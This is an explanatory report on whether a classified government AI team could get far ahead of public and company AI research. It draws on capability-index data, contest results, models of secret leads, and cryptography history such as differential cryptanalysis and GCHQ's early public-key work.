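# Could a secret government AI research team far outperform the public AI research community?

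## What the question asks and where AI research is done

A classified team is a research group that works for a government and whose results, and perhaps existence, are secret by law. The question is whether such a team working on artificial intelligence could get far ahead of the researchers and companies whose work outsiders can see.

The answer determines how much a military stands to lose by publishing its AI research. In *Embrace Open-Source Military Research to Win the AI Competition*, Léveillé (2019) urged the US Defense Department to release AI algorithms and even some of its data. He was an information scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and had spent nearly a decade on defence research programmes. He thought the government was unlikely to be well ahead of the AI community or well behind it, so a rival would learn little from the release that was not already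 public. If a classified team could be years ahead, the same release would give away something nobody else has.

Everyone else worries about being caught by surprise. If large secret leads are possible, a hostile state might have AI systems that nobody has prepared for, and public test results would show only how good the best publicly acknowledged system is. If such leads are not possible, those results are a fair guide to how advanced AI is, to within some months.

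### Four levels of visibility

The public research community, as the term is used below, means everyone whose AI methods or models outsiders can read, use or buy: universities, developers who give their models away, and companies so far as they publish or release. The last qualification matters. In 2019 Léveillé could count companies in with academics and hobbyists on rented computers, as parts of one networked community. A company today may sell one model and keep a better one. The frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, includes both. AI work therefore sits at four levels:

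- Published methods and open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that a model acquires in training) and run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is one.
- Models that companies sell to the public. Customers can use these but cannot take them apart. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents two such models, which went on sale in November 2026.
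- Unreleased company models, which a company uses or tests internally, or shows to selected partners, but does not offer to the public.
- Classified work.

Discussions of this question most often leave out unreleased company models. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) points out that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote in a post that the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches, *Same Song, New Ticker*).

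By the end of 2026 the gap may have grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources for the claim that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released. The sources are anonymous and give no measurements, and some have a side in a dispute over whether to release the models at all. However, an Anthropic mathematician has publicly presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, that came out of work with an unreleased version of Claude. Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

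Whether a secret team is "ahead of the public" depends on whom it is compared with. In August 2025 OpenAI began selling GPT-5 but kept back another model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If a classified team had finished an equally strong mathematical model that month, the team would have been ahead of GPT-5 and any model a university could download in mathematics, but level with OpenAI. If another country also had a classified team, neither team could have known how it compared with the other.

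### How to measure a lead

Scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, are the simplest way to compare AI models but a poor way to measure the size of a lead. A benchmark can no longer separate the best models once they approach full marks, and even before that a small gain in score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues.

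The research organisation Epoch AI tries to get round the first of these problems with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score for each model, with good results on hard tests counting most. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, a difficulty D and a slope a, so that a model of capability C should score about 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where 1 is full marks. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should therefore score about half. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using models that have taken several tests to link the benchmarks. It can then place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if no single test suits both.

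The scale is arbitrary, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its steady rise makes the index useful here. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after it. A later estimate, which starts from September 2024, gives 14 points a year. At these recent rates, a month of progress is a little over one point.

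That turns points into months, which are the best unit for a lead because they show how long the public would need, at its current pace, to reach what the team ahead has now. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 in June. At 14 points a year, that gap of about five points is a lead of between four and five months. Dating the lead from when a model on sale first passed Kimi K3's score gives much the same answer, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro did so in early March. The two methods can also disagree. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months and 8 points, but 8 points at the yearly rate would be nearly seven months. A lead in months is therefore too rough to give to the nearest week.

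Epoch's index cannot detect a lead of a few weeks, because its 90 per cent confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress. Epoch also scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, and nobody publishes such results for a classified model. Any estimate of a classified team's lead therefore has to come from indirect evidence, such as its staff, computing capacity and past record.

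The amount of progress made in a month also varies. Four months added under three index points at the pace before April 2024 and add about five now. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects that as progress continues to speed up, the same delay between a company's internal model and its public one will mean a larger difference in what the two can do.

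"Substantially ahead" will mean a lead of a year or more in general capability. This threshold is an editorial choice, and a six-month lead would be easier to reach. A year's lead is 14 or 15 index points, far more than the measurement error. It is also larger than the usual gap between competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) paraphrases Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as saying that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

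As an example of a year's progress, the best model on Epoch's list in June 2025 was OpenAI's o3-pro, at 147.5, and Claude Fable 5, released one day short of a year later, scored 15 points higher. A classified team that was substantially ahead of the models on sale in June 2025 would already have had a model as good as Claude Fable 5.

### Leads of different kinds

A team has a research lead if it is ahead because of what it has discovered or trained itself, and an access lead if it can use someone else's model before others can. Governments already have some access leads. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tests companies' frontier models for national security risks before release, as Delaney and Acharya describe. Officials who work with a model before customers get it are ahead of the public, even if government scientists have discovered nothing themselves.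 But an access lead cannot put a government ahead of the company that supplies the model.

A lead can also be general or narrow. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap between open and closed models as a single number, because that hides which capabilities differ. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of four months in general capability but six to seven months in cybersecurity, which supports his objection. For this reason, Epoch also publishes separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, which its *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

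The general index can miss a narrow lead, since a highly specialised model may score low on it and still be excellent at its one task. An intelligence agency might be able to read ciphers that nobody outside can break, yet have no notable general-purpose model. That lead would be real and perhaps dangerous, but it falls outside the question as posed here.

### From defence money to company laboratories

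There is some historical basis for expecting the state to be secretly ahead. Government money supported nuclear weapons, microchips and the internet at an early stage, but not all three were developed in secret. Léveillé says the Defense Department developed them and that all three were Pentagon secrets long before they became public. This account fits the atomic bomb well enough, although the wartime project that built it predates the department. It fits the other two badly, because Texas Instruments and Fairchild made the first microchips, with the military as an important early customer, and the engineers of the ARPANET, the defence-funded network from which the internet grew, published their designs.

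AI developed differently, and by 2019 the private sector was ahead. Léveillé contrasted this with hypersonic missiles, where only well-funded militaries compete, and described a field in which universities and companies commonly shared their code and test data. Companies still lead, but much of that sharing has stopped. Every model that set a record on Epoch AI's index between March 2023 and June 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and none was open-weight. The same table includes a government institute, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, whose Falcon-180B scored 111.7 in September 2023, compared with 126.2 for GPT-4, released six months earlier. Delaney and Acharya expect companies to withhold more over time, because a model that speeds up research may be worth more to its owner if used internally than if sold. A classified team could now have better AI than anything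 the public can download or buy and still be behind a handful of companies.

### The competing views

Léveillé holds that a secret team, even a government-backed one, would do little better than other teams, because the top performers on AI benchmarks perform at about the same level, which he calls the AI competition hypothesis. The opposite view is that a secret team is always ahead, because it can read everything the public community publishes and shares nothing itself. Others expect a state to win through a national project, a government-led programme as large as Manhattan or Apollo, with more money, chips and researchers than any company can gather. Some think the state trails the companies and can get ahead of the public only by using the companies' models before release.

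## The view that a secret team would gain little

In October 2019, Léveillé based his argument on the results of public AI contests. If most progress in AI came from one large networked community, as he believed, that community's contests should show how far one group can get ahead of the rest.

His main example was the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest for programs that recognise objects in photographs. He reported that 29 of the 38 submissions in 2017 classified objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy. His second example came from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests. Entrants had to alter images so that a classifier would mislabel them, and the top five of 91 submissions scored between 75 and 78 per cent. He cited these scores mainly because they were close together. He wrote that many other relevant benchmarks showed the same pattern, but he gave no figures for them.

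This clustering is the basis of his AI competition hypothesis. A secret team is one more team, so its performance should be close to the cluster too. He allowed that Russia or China might beat the AI community for a while, but not by much and probably not for long. He also cited upsets to show that more money did not guarantee better results. Undergraduates had beaten Google researchers on a benchmark called DAWNBench, and two recent graduates had recreated a language model that OpenAI was withholding.

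The hypothesis applies only to the top of the field. Léveillé noted that performance can vary widely below that, so a team can fall far behind even if it cannot get far ahead. He also believed that closed research slows a team down, so he saw falling behind as the real danger of secrecy.

### What it would mean for military research

If the hypothesis holds, a rival gains little by copying the algorithms a military publishes. It could also study them for weaknesses, but Léveillé expected the rival's countermeasures to be no better than those open-source researchers would publish anyway. He therefore wanted the Defense Department to invite such researchers to attack its algorithms, so it could fix flaws before an enemy found them. He still wanted to keep the algorithms' intended uses secret, because an unexpected use can reveal a military plan.

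He made an exception for a government that is significantly ahead of or behind the AI community. But he thinks either case is unlikely mainly because of the hypothesis itself, so anyone who doubts the hypothesis has little reason to rule out the exception.

One objection is that military problems only partly overlap with public ones. He replied that very similar algorithms do well in very different fields, and that advances in transfer learning, which reuses what a model has learnt on one task for another, were making this more common. His reply has held up well for methods. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tests the same general-purpose models on tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and cybersecurity.

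The case for this view is weaker for data. Léveillé pointed out that a military data set for detecting people would probably show them at much lower resolution than ImageNet does. A classified team with the only large collection of such images could beat everyone else at that task using an ordinary public algorithm. He proposed releasing some of the data, or slightly altered versions of it, to draw outside researchers to military problems. He also expected a rival to struggle with whatever it obtained, because a target-recognition model can lose much of its accuracy on the wrong imagery or hardware. That may make release less risky, but the team that has the data would still have an advantage, though a narrow one that would not put it ahead in general capability.

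He proposed checking when the hypothesis holds by tracking performance on established benchmarks or by organising contests and hackathons. The US government could then use the results to decide what to publish. A government could also run a more direct check in private by scoring its own classified models on public benchmarks. Outsiders can only see how close the public competitors are to one another.

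Others reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Is Still Possible* compares AI to electricity and argues that an early leader could not keep its advantage, because private companies develop AI for many uses and have market incentives to spread it quickly. This argument is about how long a lead would last, while Léveillé's was mainly about how large it could get. An opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2026) defends open-source AI in the US military, arguing that America has usually won strategic competitions by letting more people take part in innovation.

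### A worked example

A small calculation, added for this report and not taken from Léveillé's article, shows how much depends on treating the secret team as "one more team". It assumes that the 38 ImageNet submissions came from separate teams and that each team's result is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, or bell curve. Distances are measured in standard deviations, with about two thirds of the teams falling within one standard deviation of the average.

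Now add a 39th team from the same curve:

- It comes first with probability 1/39, or 2.6 per cent, since each team is equally likely to win.
- The expected gap between first and second place is about 0.4 standard deviations.
- Averaged over all possible outcomes, the newcomer therefore raises the best result by only 0.4/39, or about 0.01 standard deviations.
- Its chance of winning by more than a full standard deviation is about 1 in 500.

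The best of 38 draws is on average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. The newcomer would need an average about that much higher than everyone else's to have an even chance of beating it. If its average were five standard deviations higher, it would win more than 99% of the time.

So a secret team that is like the others will almost never be far ahead, while one that is much better on average will nearly always win. We can't tell from the spread among the 38 which kind of team it is.

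The same model also explains part of the clustering. In a field of 91 draws, the first and fifth results should be only about 0.8 standard deviations apart. The top five of a large field will therefore look close together even when the whole field is widely scattered. The Kaggle scores are what one would expect from many similar contestants.

### Weaknesses of the contest evidence

Many of the ImageNet scores were close to the maximum, where a benchmark is poor at telling programs apart. A program with 99 per cent accuracy makes a fifth as many mistakes as one with 95 per cent. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, moving from 95 to 99 per cent takes as much extra capability as moving from 50 to 84 per cent. The 29 submissions above 95 per cent may therefore have differed more than their scores suggest. This objection does not apply to the Kaggle scores, which were far below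 the maximum.

A shared data set can also cause clustering. Léveillé wrote that the results might reflect either converging designs or the limits of the data, but he did not say which. If everyone has converged on the best available design, a secret team will probably converge on it too. But if the data set limits everyone's scores, for example because some photographs have the wrong labels, a much better program might score no higher than the rest, and the clustering would reflect the limits of the test.

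The third weakness is the most serious for a question about governments. Contestants mostly had similar resources, so their results are almost no guide to how a team with 100 times the compute would perform. The students who beat Google researchers are some evidence that success doesn't depend only on money, but a benchmark entry reflects only a small part of what a company like Google can do.

A more recent comparison of this kind is between xAI's Grok 4 and an open-weight Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, both released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and the Qwen model about 4.8 × 10²⁴, a roughly hundredfold difference. Grok 4 scored 147.1 on Epoch's index and the Qwen model scored 145.0, a difference of less than two months of progress. However, Epoch marks the Grok 4 compute figure as speculative, and the two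 companies differed in much more than compute. The comparison shows that a hundredfold compute advantage in a single training run need not produce a lead of a year, though one pair does not show that compute is worth little.

### Innovation in many small pieces

The economist Robin Hanson offers one explanation for why teams cluster in contests. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that one AI team could jump far ahead of the others only if AI progress is unusually "lumpy", meaning it comes in a few large advances instead of many small ones. Research on innovation in general finds that most of its value comes from small advances, and Hanson thinks computer science and AI have followed the same pattern so far. A team gains little by hiding one small discovery among hundreds.

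Hanson argued against the idea that a single AI system might improve itself so fast that it leaves the rest of the world behind. He doubted this because "innovation is rarely that lumpy" (*How Lumpy AI Services?*, Overcoming Bias), though he accepted that there had been exceptions, including nuclear weapons.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has debated the point with Hanson for years, offered as a counterexample AlphaGo Zero, a program that discarded everything humans had worked out about the game of Go and played better as a result. Hanson replied that one big advance should not change our picture of AI progress much, just as one big earthquake should not change our estimate of how earthquakes are distributed. He said two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

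Hanson also proposed using citations, as a measure of each paper's importance, to test whether progress in machine learning is lumpier than in other fields. If it is, a few machine learning papers should take an unusually large share of the field's citations. A paper in *Science* had found that the distribution of citations looks much the same in most disciplines, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson expected to find nothing unusual in machine learning. He later added that the test could fail because citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size, which would make every field look alike however lumpy its progress. He suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant.

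A reader commenting under the post makes a better objection, which is that research can advance in small steps and still produce its results all at once. Many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb. None of them added anything to the explosion on its own, but together they took the yield from zero to 22 kilotons.

Small advances can also add up to a large lead if one team keeps enough of them to itself. Suppose a team has 50 unpublished improvements, each of which reduces the compute needed for a given result by 2 per cent. Together they would reduce the team's compute to about 36 per cent of what its rivals need, since 0.98⁵⁰ is about 0.36. Hanson's argument against a large secret lead therefore holds only as long as the improvements are scattered among many teams or become known fairly quickly.

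According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, examples of big innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change Hanson's view. In Overcoming Bias' *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, he also distinguishes ordinary innovation, which he finds smooth on the largest scales, from innovation in how people innovate, which he finds very lumpy. His argument therefore gives little reassurance about a team that secretly found a much better way of doing research.

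### The same test on 2026 data

The AI competition hypothesis was about image recognition contests in the late 2010s, but general-purpose models now allow a broader test. The table shows how many months the best model from each of thirteen developers is behind first place, based on Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 and a conversion rate of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best model | Index score | Approximate months behind |
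|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | less than 1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 9 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 11 |
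| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | 13 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.1 | 17 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 17 |

Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level. Another table from Epoch AI reverses their order, with GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0. The next six developers are within about two points of one another and four to six months behind the leader. Below them the scores spread out, with Nvidia and Mistral almost a year and a half behind. This is much like the pattern Léveillé described, close together at the top and scattered further down.

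The lead also changes often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. But it counts each model separately, so it records a change even when OpenAI replaces its own top model with a better one.

In Epoch AI's data, the company in first place changed nine times between March 2023 and June 2026, which is much less turnover than the count by model suggests. From 12 September 2024 until Anthropic took over with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, OpenAI was in first place for all but 39 days. Google led for 16 days in spring 2025 and 23 days at the end of that year.

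A company can stay in first place for a long time without ever having a large lead, because both it and its rivals keep improving. A better measure of the lead is how long another company took to pass each record. Between February 2024 and April 2026, companies set sixteen records that a rival has since passed, and the median time before that happened was about three months. The longest was seven months, for OpenAI's o3, though xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3's score in under three months.

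GPT-4 is the exception, having topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI. Google's PaLM 2-L came out two months later and scored more than eleven points lower, although its score has a wide margin of error. GPT-4 was released three and a half years after Léveillé's article and is the clearest case against his hypothesis. If a classified team had trained GPT-4 and kept it secret, it would have been about a year ahead of everyone else. A lead of that size is possible, but it has happened only once in this data.

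### How much the choice of test matters

Some tests make the companies look closer than they are. The Arena website ranks models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. In late November 2026 its top ten were within 26 points of one another, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from a Chinese technology site. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the first model to the tenth only about 54 per cent of the time. But Arena gives nearly the same score to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026 (1503), and Claude Fable 5, from June (1504). Epoch AI's scores for them differ by 7.5 points, or about six months of progress. Voters apparently cannot see that difference in ordinary conversation, or do not care about it.

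Another index shows how quickly the gaps between models can change when the tests do. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that six companies had a model scoring above 50 on its index, up from two in early June. The top three models came from three companies and were three points apart. In October the firm released a new version with harder tests and based 60 per cent of it on private questions or answers. On that version, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, with scores up to 58, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the gap between open-weight models and the leaders grew from 3 points to 12.

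New models had come out in the meantime, so the change of tests may not fully explain this. Still, it fits the objection that a shared data set can make teams look equal. Developers have more chance to prepare for public questions, on purpose or by accident, than for private ones.

The wider gap at the top did not last long. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had just overtaken a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on the same index. Google had gone from well behind the leaders to first place within weeks before losing the lead. Other companies' models led on other tests. Gemini 4 Carbon was first on Arena at the end of the month, and Kan and colleagues found GPT-6.2 Astra best on their own benchmark but poor at software engineering.

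Results on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can find its way around unfamiliar interactive environments, look at first like strong evidence against the idea that top performers cluster around one level. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best score on 24 July 2026, at 30.16 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. Six weeks later, on 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doubled that with 62.7 per cent on the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects models from different companies to the test in the same way.

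This result doesn't show that OpenAI was far ahead in general. On the October index from Artificial Analysis, the same GPT-6 Astra scored 57, one point less than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A model can be far ahead on one new kind of task and still be nearly equal to its rivals on a wide range of others. A secret team's having a large lead in a narrow area is therefore more plausible than its having a large general lead. A government could also truthfully report a spectacular result on a classified test without being much ahead overall.

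Models can cluster and still be well short of what is possible. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A better team had plenty of room to build something more capable than the clustered models, and there was no sign that any company had done so with a model it was willing to sell.

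### Who is in the cluster now

Students and individuals no longer compete to build the most capable general models. All thirteen developers in the table above are companies, and universities appear in Epoch AI's data mainly as partners, as Tsinghua University does on one of Z.ai's models. The students' successes were on narrow tasks that needed little compute, and are weak evidence of who can train a frontier model today.

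Only three companies compete for first place, Anthropic, OpenAI and, less steadily, Google, though another five or so are usually within half a year. Gaps between countries can be larger. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but the gap has ranged from four to fourteen months. A year's lead between countries has therefore occurred among publicly known models.

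Those outside the cluster can download Kimi K3 without being able to train it, so the public as a whole can stay within several months of the frontier even though very few organisations can reach it. This depends on companies like Moonshot continuing to give their models away.

In one way, the newer evidence supports Léveillé's view more strongly than his own evidence does. His contestants often submitted open code and trained models, so it is not surprising that their results were close. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep much more to themselves, yet none has stayed a year ahead of the other two since GPT-4. If secrecy by itself produced large leads, there should be some sign of it among these three companies. The comparison is imperfect because it covers only released models, and because rival companies can hire each other's staff and use each other's products.

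The comparison also applies only to a classified team with researchers as good as these companies' and a comparable amount of compute. A team with less would more likely end up in the lower part of the table, where some gaps are months and others are years. If it had far more, it would no longer be "one more team", and the ImageNet results and the 2026 scores could not be used to estimate how far ahead it might get.

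## The view that a secret team is always ahead, and the case of codebreaking

Léveillé treated a secret team as one more contestant. The opposite view is that a secret team has an advantage public contestants lack, because information flows only one way. A classified team can read every published paper and download every open-weight model, then add its own discoveries, which it has no duty to share. On this view, it cannot fall behind the public research community and must be ahead by whatever it withholds.

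People who think a secret team is always ahead usually point to codebreaking. In one online discussion, a commenter who had worked in cryptography wrote that people in the field consider the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, to be 20 to 30 years ahead of published research. Another commenter, writing in 2026, thinks that the agency is probably not far ahead any more and cannot break any widely used cipher when it is used correctly. Both claims are unverified opinions.

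The claim of a 20-to-30-year lead is also weak support for the one-way argument. The same commenter said the NSA's mathematicians mostly ignore academic work because it is behind theirs, apart from a few who watch for secrets that have become public. If so, the agency got ahead by making more discoveries than outsiders and gained little from reading their work. The commenter saw no reason to expect a similar lead in AI, since the agency had mainly recruited pure mathematicians rather than the engineers who build AI systems.

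The one-way argument does show that a classified team can fall only so far behind. In July 2026, a team that had done no research could have downloaded Kimi K3, which was four or five months behind the best model on sale, and would have needed only the chips to run it. The claim that the team must also be ahead is true but weak, because one small unpublished improvement is enough to make it true.

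The argument also applies to companies. OpenAI and Anthropic can read everything the public community publishes and withhold much of their own work, so by the same reasoning each must be ahead of the public. But we can't use the argument to determine which of two secretive teams is ahead. A classified team cannot read a company's internal results unless the company shares them or someone steals them. The one-way flow of information therefore gives a classified team an advantage over universities and open-weight developers, but not over frontier companies.

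### A simple model of the lead

In this reference's own model, the lead a team gets from the one-way flow depends on two quantities. The first, s, is the team's pace of discovery as a fraction of the public's. If s = 0.05, the team's own work adds in a year what the public adds in about two and a half weeks. The second, T, is the holding time, the number of years a typical secret result stays exclusive before outsiders rediscover it, steal it or learn it from someone who knows.

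Each year the team adds s years' worth of progress to its stock of secrets, and each secret leaves the stock after T years. Once the team is older than T, the stock stops growing and the lead settles at

lead ≈ s × T.

| | T = 6 months | T = 2 years | T = 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.05 | 9 days | 5 weeks | 9 months |
| s = 0.2 | 5 weeks | 5 months | 3 years |
| s = 1 | 6 months | 2 years | 15 years |

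The description "always ahead of the public" fits teams with very different leads. A small team whose secrets last two years is about five weeks ahead, which is less than a point and a half on Epoch AI's index and too little for the index to detect. A team that discovers as much as everyone outside it combined, and keeps each result secret for 15 years, is 15 years ahead.

To be a year ahead, the threshold for "substantially ahead", the team needs s × T to be at least 1. That means it must discover half as much as the whole public does if secrets last two years, or twice as much if they last six months.

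The lead also takes time to build. A team that starts with no secrets can be at most s × t years ahead after t years, so even the team in the bottom right of the table needs 15 years to get 15 years ahead. If a government founded a classified AI team in 2025 that matched the public's entire pace of discovery, the team could be at most two years ahead by the end of 2026, unless it started with secrets from elsewhere.

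The model rests on two assumptions, both generous to the secret team in some respects:

- Discoveries add up. Each secret contributes its full value whatever the others are, and none duplicates something the public is about to find by another route. In practice some secrets will overlap, which makes the lead smaller. But some may also speed up the search for others, which makes it larger.
- The team absorbs public work at no cost and without delay. If it takes d years to understand and reproduce what outsiders publish, its lead is only s × T − d. The small team in the example would lose its whole lead if it were more than five weeks behind on its reading, and isolation may well cost a classified team more than that.

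In the model, the gap between two secretive teams is the difference between their leads over the public. A company that discovers a fifth as much as the public and keeps its results secret for a year is about ten weeks ahead of the public. A classified team that discovers a twentieth as much and keeps its results secret for two years (s = 0.05, T = 2) would be ahead of every university but about five weeks behind the company.

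### What cryptographers knew in secret

Cryptography is the best field in which to test the argument, because several secrets have come out with dates attached.

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had one of the most famous secret leads over public research. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In January 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ wrote a classified paper arguing that this was unnecessary in principle, because the recipient could publish one key for encoding and keep another secret for decoding. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical mathematical method in November 1973. Researchers outside GCHQ later made both discoveries independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in November 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA, a cipher very close to Cocks's,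 in 1977.

GCHQ said nothing about its discovery until December 1997. For two decades other people received the credit, and nobody outside could have told from the agency's behaviour that its staff had made the discovery first. However, GCHQ gained little from its lead. The method needed too much calculation for the computers of the early 1970s, and the agency made little use of it before outsiders had built an industry on it. The papers it eventually released also do not include the idea of digital signatures, which Diffie and Hellman proposed in 1976 and which now authenticate most software and websites.

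The longest documented lead was in differential cryptanalysis, which studies a cipher by comparing how it encrypts pairs of slightly different messages. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir presented it publicly in 1990. They tried it on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM had designed in the 1970s with advice from the NSA, and found that DES resisted it unusually well. Small changes to the cipher's internal tables made it much weaker.

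Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained why in the company's research journal in 1994. IBM's team had known of the technique by 1974 and had designed the tables to withstand it, so the public was at least 16 years behind. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design criteria secret, because publishing them would have revealed the technique and reduced the American advantage over other countries. Outsiders went on designing ciphers without knowing about the technique, and several were broken with it, including FEAL, which researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT published in 1987.

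DES also provides evidence against the view that a secret team is always ahead. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published another general technique, linear cryptanalysis, which worked better on DES than Biham and Shamir's did. The designers had given DES no special protection against it, so they probably didn't know about it. The NSA could have known and not told IBM, but that would have meant letting a weakness into a standard that American banks and government offices relied on.

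The NSA had a shorter lead with the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), which produces a short fingerprint of a file so that people can detect changes to it. The NSA designed it, and the US government published it as a standard in 1993. In 1995 the government replaced it with a slightly altered version, SHA-1, because the NSA had found a weakness that it did not describe. Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack in 1998 that worked on the original but not on SHA-1. The outsiders were a little over three years behind, and they had a clue, because they could compare the two versions.

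### Cases that are harder to read

Skipjack should have been an ideal test. The NSA designed this cipher in secret during the 1980s, and when it declassified the design in June 1998, academics could see what a classified team had built. The cipher was compact and made from recognisable parts. Like most ciphers of its kind, it scrambles a message in repeated rounds, and it uses 32 of them. Within a year, Biham, Alex Biryukov and Shamir had an attack that was faster than brute force against 31 rounds, but not against all 32.

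The NSA may have known the same technique, calculated that 31 rounds were too few, and added one more, which would mean it was about a decade ahead. Or the designers may have chosen 32 for some ordinary reason and been lucky. The design fits either explanation, and the agency has not said which is right.

The other hard case is Flame, a spying program that security researchers discovered on computers in the Middle East in May 2012. It used a forged certificate to pass itself off as a Microsoft update. To forge the certificate, Flame's makers had to find two files with the same fingerprint, called a collision, in an old algorithm named MD5. Marc Stevens, a cryptographer at the Dutch research institute CWI, reconstructed part of their method and found that it was not in the published literature. The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, reported that the United States and Israel had developed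 Flame together, but neither government has confirmed this.

Academics used such a collision to forge a certificate 14 months before Flame's makers did, so the dates don't support the common claim that Flame proves governments are ahead. Stevens and two colleagues published a method of producing these collisions in 2007, and he and others used one to forge a certificate in December 2008. Flame's forged certificate dates from February 2010. Its makers used a different method from the public one, perhaps because they had developed theirs earlier and in secret.

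| Secret | Who knew, and by when | When outsiders had it | Time exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | GCHQ, January 1970 | November 1976 | nearly 7 years |
| Practical public-key cipher | GCHQ, November 1973 | 1977 | about 3½ years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA, 1974 | 1990 | at least 16 years |
| Weakness in the first SHA | NSA, 1995 | 1998 | at least 3 years |
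| Flame's type of MD5 collision | Flame's makers, February 2010 | 2007, by another method | none shown |

The last column gives holding times (T in the model), which are easy to mistake for leads. The NSA and IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret for 16 years, but the NSA wasn't necessarily 16 years ahead in the whole field. Holding times in the first four cases average about seven years. At that average, the agency would have to make discoveries roughly three to four times as fast as everyone outside it to have a general lead of 20 to 30 years.

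The sample is biased, though, because it includes only secrets that came out. Any discovery the agencies have kept secret since 1970 is missing, and those would be the longest-held of all. Agencies may also be more willing to release discoveries that make them look clever. The history supports leads of several years in particular techniques, and one of more than 15 years, but it neither confirms nor rules out the figure of 20 to 30 years.

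### Why the lead was large and why it shrank

In the early 1970s the NSA and its allies employed most of the world's cryptographers. They had inherited methods, staff and habits from the Second World War, and had first pick of talented mathematicians and the largest computers. Hardly anyone else worked on the subject, apart from a few companies such as IBM, which consulted the NSA. In the model's terms, s was probably above 1, and T was long because so few people could rediscover anything.

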